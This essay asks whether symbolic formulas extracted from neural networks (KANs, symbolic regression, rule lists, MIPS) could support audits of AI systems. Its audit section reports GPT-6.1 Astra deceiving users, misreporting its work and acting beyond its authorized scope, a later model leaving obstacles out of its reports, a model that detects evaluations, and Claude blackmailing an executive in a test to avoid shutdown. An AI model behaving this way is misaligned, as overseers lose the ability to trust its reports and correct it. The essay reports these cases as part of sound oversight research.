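# Symbolic formulas as a model for auditing advanced AI systems

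## What an audit of an AI system asks, and what a formula for a network is

An audit of an AI system examines the system against stated criteria, and the auditor must justify the verdict to others. The obvious method is to give the system inputs and look at what comes out. For some small neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote), researchers can also rewrite the trained network as a short equation and use algebra to work out what it will do. People disagree about whether anything like this could help with oversight of far larger systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Oversight here means the continuing ability to know what a system does and to correct it. Whether such a method could help depends a good deal on what the auditor wants to know and on what exactly the equation describes.

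### Two systems to audit

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, work through about as easy a case as one could ask for. The data come from the function exp(sin(πx) + y²), which takes two numbers and returns one. An imagined user who does not know the function trains a small network on the data, prunes it (removes the parts that contribute little to the output) and ends up with the expression

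1.0 e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)),

which is the function that generated the data, with π cut to two decimals. The network is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, a design whose connections carry adjustable curves.

Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and the auditor's rules forbid any output above 5. The output exceeds 5 exactly when sin(πx) + y² exceeds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. A sine is never more than 1, so y² must then be above 0.61. The auditor therefore knows, without running the network, that no input with y between −0.78 and 0.78 breaks the rule.

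GPT-6.1 Astra is a different sort of system, a language model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. It was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help in ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex. OpenAI dropped the release in late September. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters dispatch of September 28, OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It showed more deception than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI has since confirmed the decision. In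 the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Jain says the model improved in some areas, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI's staff had the easier kind of verdict to reach here, because a few recorded violations are enough to show that a model does not stay within its authorized scope, whereas a claim that it will stay within scope covers every task that users will ever set. A decision to release a model needs something closer to that second claim. OpenAI made such a decision in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the model's system card, the safety report that developers publish with such models. In the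 card, OpenAI rates the new model about level with the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI had nothing like the inequality above to support either decision.

### Four audit questions

An auditor of a model like Astra would want answers to these:

1. What does the system do on inputs that nobody has tested?
2. Which inputs trigger a forbidden action?
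3. Does the system pursue an objective that its developer did not intend?
4. Is a claim that the developer has made about the system true?

Tests show how an AI system behaves on the inputs tested, and applying the results to other inputs requires assuming that they resemble the tested ones. That assumption is doubtful for GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that Astra recognizes when it is being evaluated and mentions this in its written reasoning much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own tests somewhat useless. If a model behaves differently in ordinary use than when it detects a test, running more tests only gives the auditor more information about how it behaves when tested.

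To answer the question about triggers, an auditor starts from an output and works back to the inputs that produce it. This matters most when the forbidden action is rare, because randomly sampled inputs may never trigger it. The auditor first needs a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is exact enough to check. "No output above 5" is one example. "No use of outside services without the user's permission" is harder to check because somebody must first decide what counts as permission, and a formula for the model would not settle that.

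Unintended objectives are even harder to identify. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a stress test in which Anthropic gave its chatbot Claude access to the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the system down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Anthropic says that it never instructed the model to do this. The researchers had deliberately removed the ethical ways out, so the result is evidence that such behavior can occur but rather poor evidence of how often it would. The message could reflect a standing aim of avoiding shutdown, which would show up in other situations too, or a reaction to this one contrived scene. An auditor would want to know which, but can't tell from the text of the message.

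Audits also check developers' claims, such as those in OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI writes that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", and that it drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. An auditor with access could check the count by rerunning the simulation. To check the claim about scope, the auditor would also have to find out whether the flagging method catches what it should and whether OpenAI's internal tasks resemble those of its customers. A narrow claim is probably the easiest item on the list to audit, but a broad one leads back to the question of untested inputs.

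### Networks, parameters and formulas

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one to recognize dogs, in Chicago Booth's example, developers give it millions of labeled images. The network outputs a prediction for each image, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The parameters normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with every input.

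The pruned network of Liu and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. When x = 0.5 and y = 1, one connection turns x into sin(0.5π) = 1, and another turns y into 1² = 1. The node where they meet adds them to get 2, and a last connection turns 2 into e², about 7.39. The 2 is an activation, while the parameters are the numbers that set the shapes of the three connections' curves. Before pruning, the network had five nodes in the middle and fifteen curves. With 50 segments per curve, roughly the setting at which Liu and colleagues found the lowest error on unseen data, it would have 750 parameters. Large language models have billions, which Chicago Booth notes is too many for anyone to trace the connections across a whole system.

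Input dimension is the count of separate numbers that a network takes in, and the small example owes a lot to having only two. An auditor who tried a thousand values of x with each of a thousand values of y would run a million tests, which is a trivial load for a computer, and would hardly need the formula. But Liu and colleagues also fit networks to a function of 100 inputs, the exponential of the average of sin²(πxᵢ/2) over all of them. A grid of the same fineness would now take 10³⁰⁰ tests. The formula still gives the range of outputs at a glance: each squared sine lies between 0 and 1, so their average does too, and the output always lies between 1 and e, about 2.72. (Liu and colleagues knew the function beforehand and chose the shape of the network to suit it, a luxury that an auditor would not have.)

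A language model takes in text split into units called tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but 54,000 tasks are a very small sample of the rest.

A closed-form expression, or formula, is a finite expression built from variables, constants and a fixed set of familiar operations such as +, ×, sin and exp. Bessel functions, which are common in physics, count as closed-form only if the set includes them. Liu and colleagues point out that if the set leaves them out, symbolic regression, a search over expressions for a short one that fits the data, cannot find a Bessel function, though a KAN can still approximate its curve numerically.

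A finite formula need not be short. An ordinary neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple fixed function, and the other operations in a language model are similarly elementary. So anyone who had the parameters could, in principle, write the whole model as one closed-form expression for inputs of a given length. The expression would be exact, but it would contain billions of constants and nobody could read it. People who propose formulas as an aid to auditing want short ones.

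A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate another, and a formula can serve as one. In the KAN example, the user replaces each learned curve with a named function and then continues training, so the final network is itself the formula. If the user had instead fitted a formula to the network's outputs and kept using the network, the formula would be a surrogate. Anything an auditor proved about the formula would then hold for the network only as far as the two matched.

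### What the formula is about

In the two-input example, one formula describes the process that generated the data, the network's output for each input, and the steps the pruned network takes to compute that output (a sine, a square, a sum and an exponential). This is particular to the example. In general these are three different things, and a formula can be right about one and wrong about another.

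A formula could describe a model's behavior perfectly and still have the causal order of the world backwards. Fires set off smoke alarms, but as Chicago Booth observes, a model that learns only to predict can treat "alarm predicts fire" as just as good a rule as "fire predicts alarm". A scientist who trains a network on measurements is looking for the law behind them, so if the network strays from the law at the edge of the data, she keeps the law and discards the network. An auditor has to judge the network that people are going to use, so he must report where it strays.

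Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, even when the function is simple multiplication. The nodes of a KAN can only add, yet Liu and colleagues note that a KAN with two middle nodes can represent the product xy exactly. The network can compute x + y in one node and x² + y² in the other, then square x + y, subtract x² + y² and halve the result. If the inputs are positive, one middle node is enough, since the network can add the logarithms of x and y and take the exponential of the sum. Both networks have the formula xy over positive inputs, so an auditor could not tell them apart by testing their outputs on those inputs. Chicago Booth describes the same thing in large models, where many internal paths can lead to identical predictions.

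The kind of formula that is relevant to an audit depends on what the developer claims. A formula for behavior would be enough for claims about untested inputs and triggers, provided that it holds for all the inputs in question and not just the sample used to fit it. Claims about unintended objectives probably require an account of the computation, whether or not that account is an equation, because a system with such an objective may behave exactly like a system without one most of the time. A formula for the world cannot be used to check any of these claims until someone has shown that the network follows it.

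Researchers hold three positions. Advocates of formulas say that trained networks, or useful parts of them, can be turned into short expressions, which auditors could check much as engineers check an equation. Skeptics reply that this works only where there is a compact law to find, meaning a short rule that determines the output from a few measured variables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it, and their explanations need not end in a formula.

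## How a readable formula is extracted from a trained network

A readable formula is hard to extract from an ordinary network because the network's parameters are weights in long sums, and a single weight has no shape that a person could recognize. A KAN is easier to work with because it consists of curves that each have one input and one output. A person can plot each curve and see which familiar function it resembles.

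### A network made of curves

The design takes its name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It concerns continuous functions of n variables that each lie between 0 and 1. Any such function satisfies

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ( Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ) )

for some choice of continuous one-variable functions Φⱼ and φⱼᵢ, where i runs from 1 to n and j from 1 to 2n + 1. Addition is thus the only operation that ever combines two variables. For a function of two variables, the theorem calls for ten inner functions and five outer ones.

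For a long time the theorem did little for machine learning, because the curves it guarantees may be jagged or even fractal, in which case training is unlikely to find them. Liu and colleagues therefore give up the theorem's fixed arrangement. They treat one round of applying curves and adding the results as a layer, so that the j-th output of a layer is Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ), and they stack any number of layers of any width. They know of no version of the theorem that covers these deeper networks, so they rely on an expectation that most functions in science are smooth and have simple parts. In one of their examples, three layers of smooth curves can exactly reproduce exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)), while two layers perhaps cannot.

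Each curve is a B-spline (a chain of short cubic pieces that join smoothly) plus a fixed background function:

φ(x) = w₁ · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w₂ · Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x).

Every Bᵢ is a small bump that is zero outside a few neighboring segments. Training adjusts the heights cᵢ and the two weights, and changing one height bends the curve only near that bump. A spline can take almost any smooth shape, which makes the network accurate but also means that nothing pushes its curves toward named functions.

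### From fifteen curves to one equation

The example from the previous section, exp(sin(πx) + y²), shows the whole procedure. A user who does not know the function starts with a network of shape [2, 5, 1], which has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output. This is also the shape in the theorem for n = 2. One middle node would be enough, but the user cannot know that yet.

She trains the network to predict well and to use few curves. For the second aim she needs a measure of how much a curve contributes. Liu and colleagues use its average absolute value over the N training examples, so the size of curve k is

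sₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ |φₖ(xᵢ)|,

where xᵢ is the number that reaches the curve on example i. From these sizes they compute two penalties for each layer, an L1 penalty and an entropy penalty:

L = Σₖ sₖ and S = −Σₖ (sₖ/L) log(sₖ/L).

Training then minimizes the prediction error plus a constant times the sum of L and S over all layers. (The two penalties can have different weights, but usually both weights are 1.)

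The L1 penalty shrinks curves, but it can be the same for one large curve as for several small ones. Suppose all five middle nodes compute the same sum h = sin(πx) + y², and each outgoing curve contributes one fifth of eʰ. Together the five curves have the same L1 penalty as a single curve eʰ, but their entropy is log 5, about 1.61, while the single curve's is 0. The entropy penalty therefore favors a few large curves over many small ones, and without it Liu and colleagues found many duplicates in the trained network.

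The program then prunes the network, keeping a middle node only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have a size above 0.01. In the example, four of the five nodes fail this test, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves. If these curves are exactly the sine, the square and the exponential, and x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their sizes are about 0.64, 0.33 and 1.85, all far above the threshold. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 1, 1] network directly, it reached a lower error on unseen data than the five-node version.

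However, measuring a curve's size by its average over examples is risky for an auditor. Suppose a middle node adds nothing to the output on 999 of 1,000 inputs and adds 5 on the other. The size of its outgoing curve is 0.005, so pruning deletes the node, along with the kind of rare behavior that an auditor looking for triggers most wants to find.

The user now replaces each remaining curve with a named function, a step that Liu and colleagues call symbolification. She may recognize the shapes by eye, or she can ask the program to suggest candidates. A learned sine will rarely be the textbook sine, because training can shift and stretch it, so the program fits

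φ(x) ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d

to sampled points of the curve, where f is the candidate function. It searches over a grid of values for a and b, refining the grid as it goes. For given a and b, ordinary linear regression supplies c and d.

Once the user has matched each of the three curves to a known function, only twelve adjustable numbers are left, four for each curve. She trains these a little longer, and the error falls to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, which shows that she has the right expression. The program then composes the functions into the formula quoted in the previous section. The error falls this far only because the data contain no noise and an exact formula exists. With real measurements, the error levels off above zero whether or not the user chose the right functions.

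Even in this easy case, the result depends on the settings. Liu and colleagues report that pruning can leave a larger network than the problem needs if the random starting point is unlucky. When they gave the splines too few segments, the computation tended to spread over several curves, which made the network harder to interpret.

### Searching over expressions

Symbolic regression, the older way to get a formula from data, searches for the expression directly. PySR, an open-source program by the physicist Miles Cranmer, does this by imitating evolution. It stores each expression as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. In the running example, exp is at the top with a plus sign below it, and the plus sign's two branches hold sin(πx) and the square of y. This tree has eight nodes, and the node count is PySR's default measure of length.

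The program begins with a population of random trees. It repeatedly picks a few, takes the fittest and copies it with a change, such as a different operator, a new branch or a branch from another tree. The copy replaces the oldest member of the population. Occasionally, a numerical optimizer tunes the constants, since random changes would rarely find a precise value such as 3.14159.

A longer expression can almost always fit a little better by following the noise, so error alone is a poor basis for choosing a formula. PySR therefore keeps the most accurate expression it has found at each length. The user can plot error against length and look for the point where extra length stops reducing the error much. By default, PySR scores each expression by the drop in the logarithm of the error from the next shorter expression on the list, divided by the number of nodes added. It then picks the expression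 with the highest score among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the list.

Suppose the list for a noisy version of the example has three entries: exp(y²), with 3 nodes and an error of 1.8; the true expression, with 8 nodes and an error of 0.01; and a 14-node expression with an error of 0.0098. The true expression scores ln(180)/5, or about 1.04. The longest one scores about 0.003, and exp(y²) is too inaccurate to qualify, so PySR picks the true expression. The rule is sensible, but it is a convention. If the user had not allowed squaring, y² would become y × y and the same function would have 9 nodes.

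Liu and colleagues argue that symbolic regression is brittle because it either succeeds or fails, with no partial result to work from, whereas a KAN has curves that the user can inspect and correct. This seems somewhat overstated for PySR, which lists the best formula it found at each length. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference mainly with a story about an imagined student, not a measured comparison. The two approaches also overlap, since researchers can run symbolic regression on a trained network's inputs and outputs instead of on measurements. This is called symbolic distillation, and some researchers have tried it on parts of language models.

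### The knot signature

A harder test comes from mathematics, where the researchers had no formula in advance. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one deforms the loop without cutting it. In 2021 a team from DeepMind and several mathematicians trained a network to predict one invariant, an even whole number called the signature, from other invariants, then checked which inputs the predictions depended on most. The mathematicians then found that the signature is roughly half of a quantity they named the slope, and proved a bound on the difference between the slope and twice the signature.

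Liu and colleagues gave the same problem to a KAN with 17 invariants as inputs, a single middle node and 14 outputs, one for each possible value of the signature. This KAN has 31 curves and about 200 parameters. It predicted the signature correctly for 81.6% of test knots, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's network, which has about 300,000 parameters. Soon after the paper first appeared, a laboratory at Georgia Tech found that an ordinary network with only 60 parameters reaches 80%, a result that Liu and colleagues describe as public but unpublished. The problem therefore requires far fewer parameters than DeepMind used, and the KAN's small size is poor evidence that KANs need especially few.

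Three inputs did most of the work: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μᵣ and μᵢ. A KAN restricted to these three still scored 78.2%. Liu and colleagues then turned to formulas, and the slope is the one to beat:

λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²), with 83.1% accuracy.

Their most accurate KAN formula, which they label D, reaches 84.0%. The brackets in the published version are ambiguous. Grouped to suit a network with two middle nodes, it reads

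−0.09 + 1.04 exp(−9.59P²) − 1.09 exp(−7.6Q), where

P = −0.62 sin(0.61μᵣ + 7.26) − 0.32 tan(0.03λ − 6.59) + 1 − 0.11 exp(−1.77(0.31 − μᵢ)²)

Q = 0.65(1 − 0.01λ)³ + 0.27 arctan(0.53μᵢ − 0.6) + 0.09 + exp(−2.58(1 − 0.36μᵣ)²).

Formula F is shorter and leaves out μᵢ altogether, but its accuracy is only 77.8%:

(2.94 − 2.92(1 − 0.10μᵣ)²) / (0.32(0.18 − μᵣ)² + 5.36(1 − 0.04λ)² + 0.50).

All three are closed-form expressions, and D is the most accurate. Yet it is hard to imagine a mathematician conjecturing a theorem from D. Its values agree almost perfectly with the slope on the data (the squared correlation is 0.997), so D is nearly equivalent to the human formula, but a reader couldn't guess this from its sines and tangents. An auditor could calculate D for any knot and still have trouble saying what makes the signature large.

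Assumptions from the user can close much of the gap. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer is a ratio of two polynomials, they got 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²), which has 82.8% accuracy and resembles the formula for the slope. Formula F also depends on a human decision, since they trained one KAN for the numerator and another for the denominator and did the division by hand.

The same thing happened in a physics problem, which was to find the boundary between electron states that spread through a material and states that stay in one place. The exact boundary for one model classifies 98.6% of the data correctly. Fully automatic symbolification gave a complicated formula of sines, arctangents and exponentials with 97.1% accuracy. A user who insisted on linear and quadratic functions got a much simpler formula with 95.4% accuracy. In both problems, the readable formula came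 from someone who already had an idea of what a good answer should look like.

### Networks that find their own algebra

A KAN may also arrive at a correct function by a route its user would not have chosen. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] network on the product xy, the result multiplied by way of squares, though nobody had built in this method. Pruning left only the two middle nodes the method requires, with linear and quadratic curves. For the quotient of two positive numbers, training produced a network that used logarithms and a single middle node.

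Algebra turns these back into a product and a quotient if the coefficients are exact, but fitted coefficients seldom are. If a network computes 0.50(x + y)² − 0.49(x² + y²), the formula simplifies to xy + 0.01(x² + y²), and the reader has to decide whether the small extra term is a rounding error or part of what the network does. A later version of KANs avoids this conversion by adding nodes that multiply.

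Velocity addition is the more impressive case, although the evidence for it is thinner. In special relativity, two velocities u and v along the same line, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues first worked out by hand how a KAN could compute this with sums, products and a division, and needed five layers. Pruning a trained network left just two. Afterwards they recognized why so few might be enough. Physicists define the rapidity of a velocity as its inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, and rapidities simply add:

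(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

(The paper mistakenly prints arctan instead of artanh.) The paper suggests that someone who had never heard of rapidity might discover it by looking at such a network. That may be so, but the formula needs only one middle node, and the paper's results table lists two for the pruned network. The network and the formula match in their number of layers, which is weaker evidence than if someone had fitted a pair of the network's curves and found them to be artanh. It also took the researchers' knowledge of physics to turn a two-layer network into a statement about rapidity. The paper notes that automatically pruned networks may become harder to interpret because they squeeze information into less space than people are used to.

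### Why extraction is unstable

Symbolification as described above is prone to giving a different formula each time someone reruns it, because it treats each curve in isolation. That makes it of doubtful use to an auditor, even if every formula fits.

Identifying the right function is hard partly because different functions can look alike over a limited range. Between −1 and 1, the curve 200(1 − cos(0.1x)) differs from x² by less than 0.001, and a cosine is a shifted sine, so a program comparing the two candidates on a slightly imperfect spline chooses almost at random. Yet at x = 30, the parabola gives 900 and the cosine about 398. The search for a and b can also get stuck at a poor setting for the right function, which can lead the program to select a wrong one.

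An error in fitting a curve also matters more in some places than in others. If a curve feeds an exponential, an error of 0.1 in the curve changes the result by about 10%, whereas the same error in a curve that feeds nothing else may hardly matter. Fitting curves one by one ignores this. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) adds that early mistakes spread, because later curves must then compensate for them.

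Their remedy is to test each candidate inside the network. The program replaces the most important remaining spline with a candidate function, briefly retrains the whole network and records the overall error. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. After trying them all, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next spline. With their 25 candidate functions and 100 training steps per trial, each spline takes 2,500 steps, so they also propose a version that needs less computation. In that version, each connection starts as a weighted blend of all the candidates. Training adjusts the weights, periodic pruning drops the weakest candidates, and the full trial procedure runs only on the five that remain.

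Sovrano and colleagues tested these methods on ten equations from the Feynman collection, a standard set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. They varied the width of the network, the strength of the penalties and the number of pruning rounds, and compared the median test error with that of isolated fitting. A method that tests candidates in the network had the lowest median on seven of the ten equations, with reductions between 63.0% and 99.8%. The advantage over isolated fitting was statistically significant on six of those seven. One of the two largest reductions, from 9.49 to 0.0212, came on the friction law F = μN, a product of two numbers. Isolated fitting did badly there even though the networks had multiplication nodes available.

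On the other three equations, the best results came from applying isolated fitting to a KAN with bell-shaped building blocks instead of splines. So part of the instability comes from how the network represents its curves. The smallest improvement, 13.6%, also came from this combination and was not statistically significant. The blended method, which needs less computation, gave no valid result on some equations, probably because pruning removed good candidates before the weights had settled.

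The problem can be large even when only the random seed changes. On the formula for kinetic energy in three dimensions, isolated fitting had a mean squared error of 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. Testing in the network reduced these to 0.74 and 0.39. However, Sovrano and colleagues switched off the baseline's optional preference for simple functions, which weakens the comparison. They also measured prediction error, not whether repeated runs produce the same formula, and inspected the formulas only informally. The gain in consistency, which an auditor would care about most, is therefore still somewhat uncertain.

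### Putting named functions into training

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, make named functions available while the network is still learning, reasoning that splines can learn shapes that have no names. Each curve in their network is a sum of terms from a dictionary that includes functions such as sin(x) and 1/x, polynomials, waves of several frequencies and an ordinary spline. Training can switch each term on or off. Because the usual training methods need small adjustments, each switch begins as a probability and gradually becomes definitely on or off.

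The training objective charges for every term that stays on:

½ log(error) + β · k · log(n)/(2n),

where k is the expected number of terms, n is the number of training examples and β sets how strict the charge is. With the 659 examples that they used to predict the strength of concrete, and β = 1, a term has to reduce the squared error by about 1% to pay for itself. A spline counts as about 15 terms, so it has to achieve about 14%. In the typical model for concrete, no splines survived.

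That model had about 76 effective parameters, compared with 6,720 for a standard KAN. It explained 89.4% of the variation in strength on unseen samples, while the standard KAN explained 91.5%. Bagrow and Bongard also measured symbolic fidelity, the share of active curves that a short expression can match within a set tolerance. When the expression was limited to a single function and could deviate from the curve by at most 1% of the curve's spread, the median was 77.8% for their method and zero for the standard KAN. They acknowledge that the measure may favor their method when the expressions used for scoring resemble those in the dictionary.

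This strictness can reduce accuracy, even where an exact formula exists. On ten textbook formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, each fitted with three network shapes, the standard KAN brought its typical error below 1% of the output's spread in 29 of 30 cases, while the new method did so in 23. In a simulated ecosystem of three species with chaotic populations, the new method cut the parameters from 405 to about 88, but the error for a single time step rose about fivefold. That error was still tiny, but the typical model was no longer chaotic when run forward. With a weaker penalty, accuracy improved and some of the chaos returned, though not for every random seed. On another chaotic system, the Ikeda map from optics, the smaller network was more accurate.

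Symbolic fidelity applies to each curve separately. Bagrow and Bongard point out that a network can still produce a cumbersome formula when every curve has a short expression, and the concrete-strength model has about 61 active curves. The names of the functions can also mislead. In one fitted model, the branch that contributes most to the predicted gain in strength between day 3 and day 365 combines a straight line in the logarithm of age with two wave terms, although concrete does not harden in waves. The sum rises smoothly and ever more slowly over that period, as it should, but the formula does not guarantee that this continues at later ages.

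## The case for formulas as a route to oversight

An unstable extraction method is less of a problem for an auditor if the developer then discards the network and runs the extracted formula. The auditor can examine that formula directly, so it no longer matters whether another run would have produced a different one or whether it matches the network at every point. Much of the case for formulas depends on this kind of replacement. A developer could use a readable model from the start, translate a trained network into code and run that instead, or replace some of the network's parts with formulas. A more modest proposal leaves the deployed network as it is. Researchers would build other networks whose formulas they already know and use them to test auditors' tools.

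### Using a readable model from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against explaining opaque models after the fact. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, she says, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If the explanation and the model agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody can be sure which.

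Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the fitted model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

Her alternative has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. With that many entries, typing errors become a problem. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

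An auditor can tell from reading the three rules what they predict for untested inputs and which inputs lead to a prediction of arrest. The rules predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. People may disagree about whether this difference is acceptable, but they can start debating it as soon as they have read the rules.

The program that found the rules, CORELS, minimizes

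(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Rudin reports that CORELS found the provably best list for the Broward data in under a minute. A KAN has no comparable guarantee, since its formula can change with the random seed and nobody can say how far it is from the best one.

But COMPAS is a weak comparison. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if it were not a trade secret. In *Opening the Black-Box*, Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025) compare readable models with actual neural networks. They trained KANs and ordinary networks on eight nuclear engineering datasets, then turned the KANs into equations. When the number of outputs was limited, the KANs had comparable accuracy, slightly lower in some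 cases and higher in others. They call the results "perfectly interpretable", which seems generous, because the equations vary in length and, as with the knot formulas, a person can have a complete equation and still learn little from it.

These examples all involve a modest number of named, measured quantities. Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer is mainly about data of this kind, and a prompt to a language model is nothing like it. She replies that researchers have built some forms of interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, and that belief in a trade-off has kept others from trying. She accepts that some field might require a complete black box, but has not found such a need in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. None of these fields is much like open-ended conversation or programming. In *Constructability*, Ségerie and Gédéon suggest avoiding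 this difficulty by having opaque language models design systems that people can review, and then using those systems in place of the models.

Even if no readable model can do what a chatbot does, Rudin's proposals would reduce the number of decisions that depend on opaque systems. She considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists, so black boxes would rarely pass. Rudin's weaker alternative would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, but this would still let an auditor check a developer's claim that the task requires an opaque model.

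### Translating a network into code

Nobody knows how to program a language model's abilities directly, so a developer who wants them must first train a network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that the developer then discard the network, because "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." Networks learn well because their outputs change smoothly with their parameters, so the developer can always compute a direction of improvement, which is not possible when searching over computer programs. This advantage ends with training, and the finished network is only one of many ways to carry out whatever algorithm it has learned.

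They therefore propose that AI systems discover an algorithm, write it as conventional code and attach a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification set by people. Computer chips would block powerful programs that lacked such a proof. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and one checker for a standard proof system is only 300 lines of Python. An auditor would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, as long as people wrote the checker.

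This would be close to ideal for an auditor, because a proof covers every input, tested or not, and it would apply to the code that actually runs. The code would not need to reproduce the network exactly, as long as it met the specification and performed the task.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is probably the only way to control very capable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. But this argument concerns proofs that exist in principle. A true statement about a large program may have only proofs that are too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof does not mean that the program is unsafe.

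The proposal also requires extracting the code from the network. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a model could write down its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down how objects fall, but they concede that this may require an AI of human-level generality, by which time it could be too late. They also suggest that a second AI with full access to the network's parameters could extract the code using mechanistic interpretability.

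Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried an automated version of this on a small scale. Their program, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory from step to step. At step i, such a network computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the memory (a list of numbers) and yᵢ is the output. To add two binary numbers, for example, the network reads one digit of each number per step, starting with the lowest, and outputs one digit of the sum.

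MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data. Its parameters usually still look random because many settings give the same behavior. For instance, one can stretch or rotate the network's memory and undo the change wherever the network reads it. MIPS uses this freedom to put the parameters into a simple standard form, then rounds any that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.

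Next, MIPS examines the memory states. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, matching the four possible values of two bits. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. In tasks with whole numbers, the states tend to form a grid. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

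Once the states have labels, f and g are just tables that give an output for each combination of inputs, and MIPS looks for the simplest formula that reproduces each table. If c and d are the current digits and b is the carry, its program for addition uses

new digit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise.

The first line gives 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. This is ordinary column addition in binary. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, although they had to do much of the work by hand.

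Putting the parameters into standard form makes the resulting program much easier to understand. Without this step, the program for summing the last five numbers starts its variables at values such as 198 and 483, and one of its rules subtracts b from c and adds 190. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. A person could run either version, but would only recognize what the second is doing.

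MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when the researchers asked it to write programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed. That comparison is old now, and MIPS's 30 failures are more relevant to an audit. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in almost half the cases a small network carried out a fairly simple algorithm without error and MIPS could not write the algorithm down. MIPS succeeded with addition in base 2 but not in base 3, and with the parity of the last three bits but not the last four.

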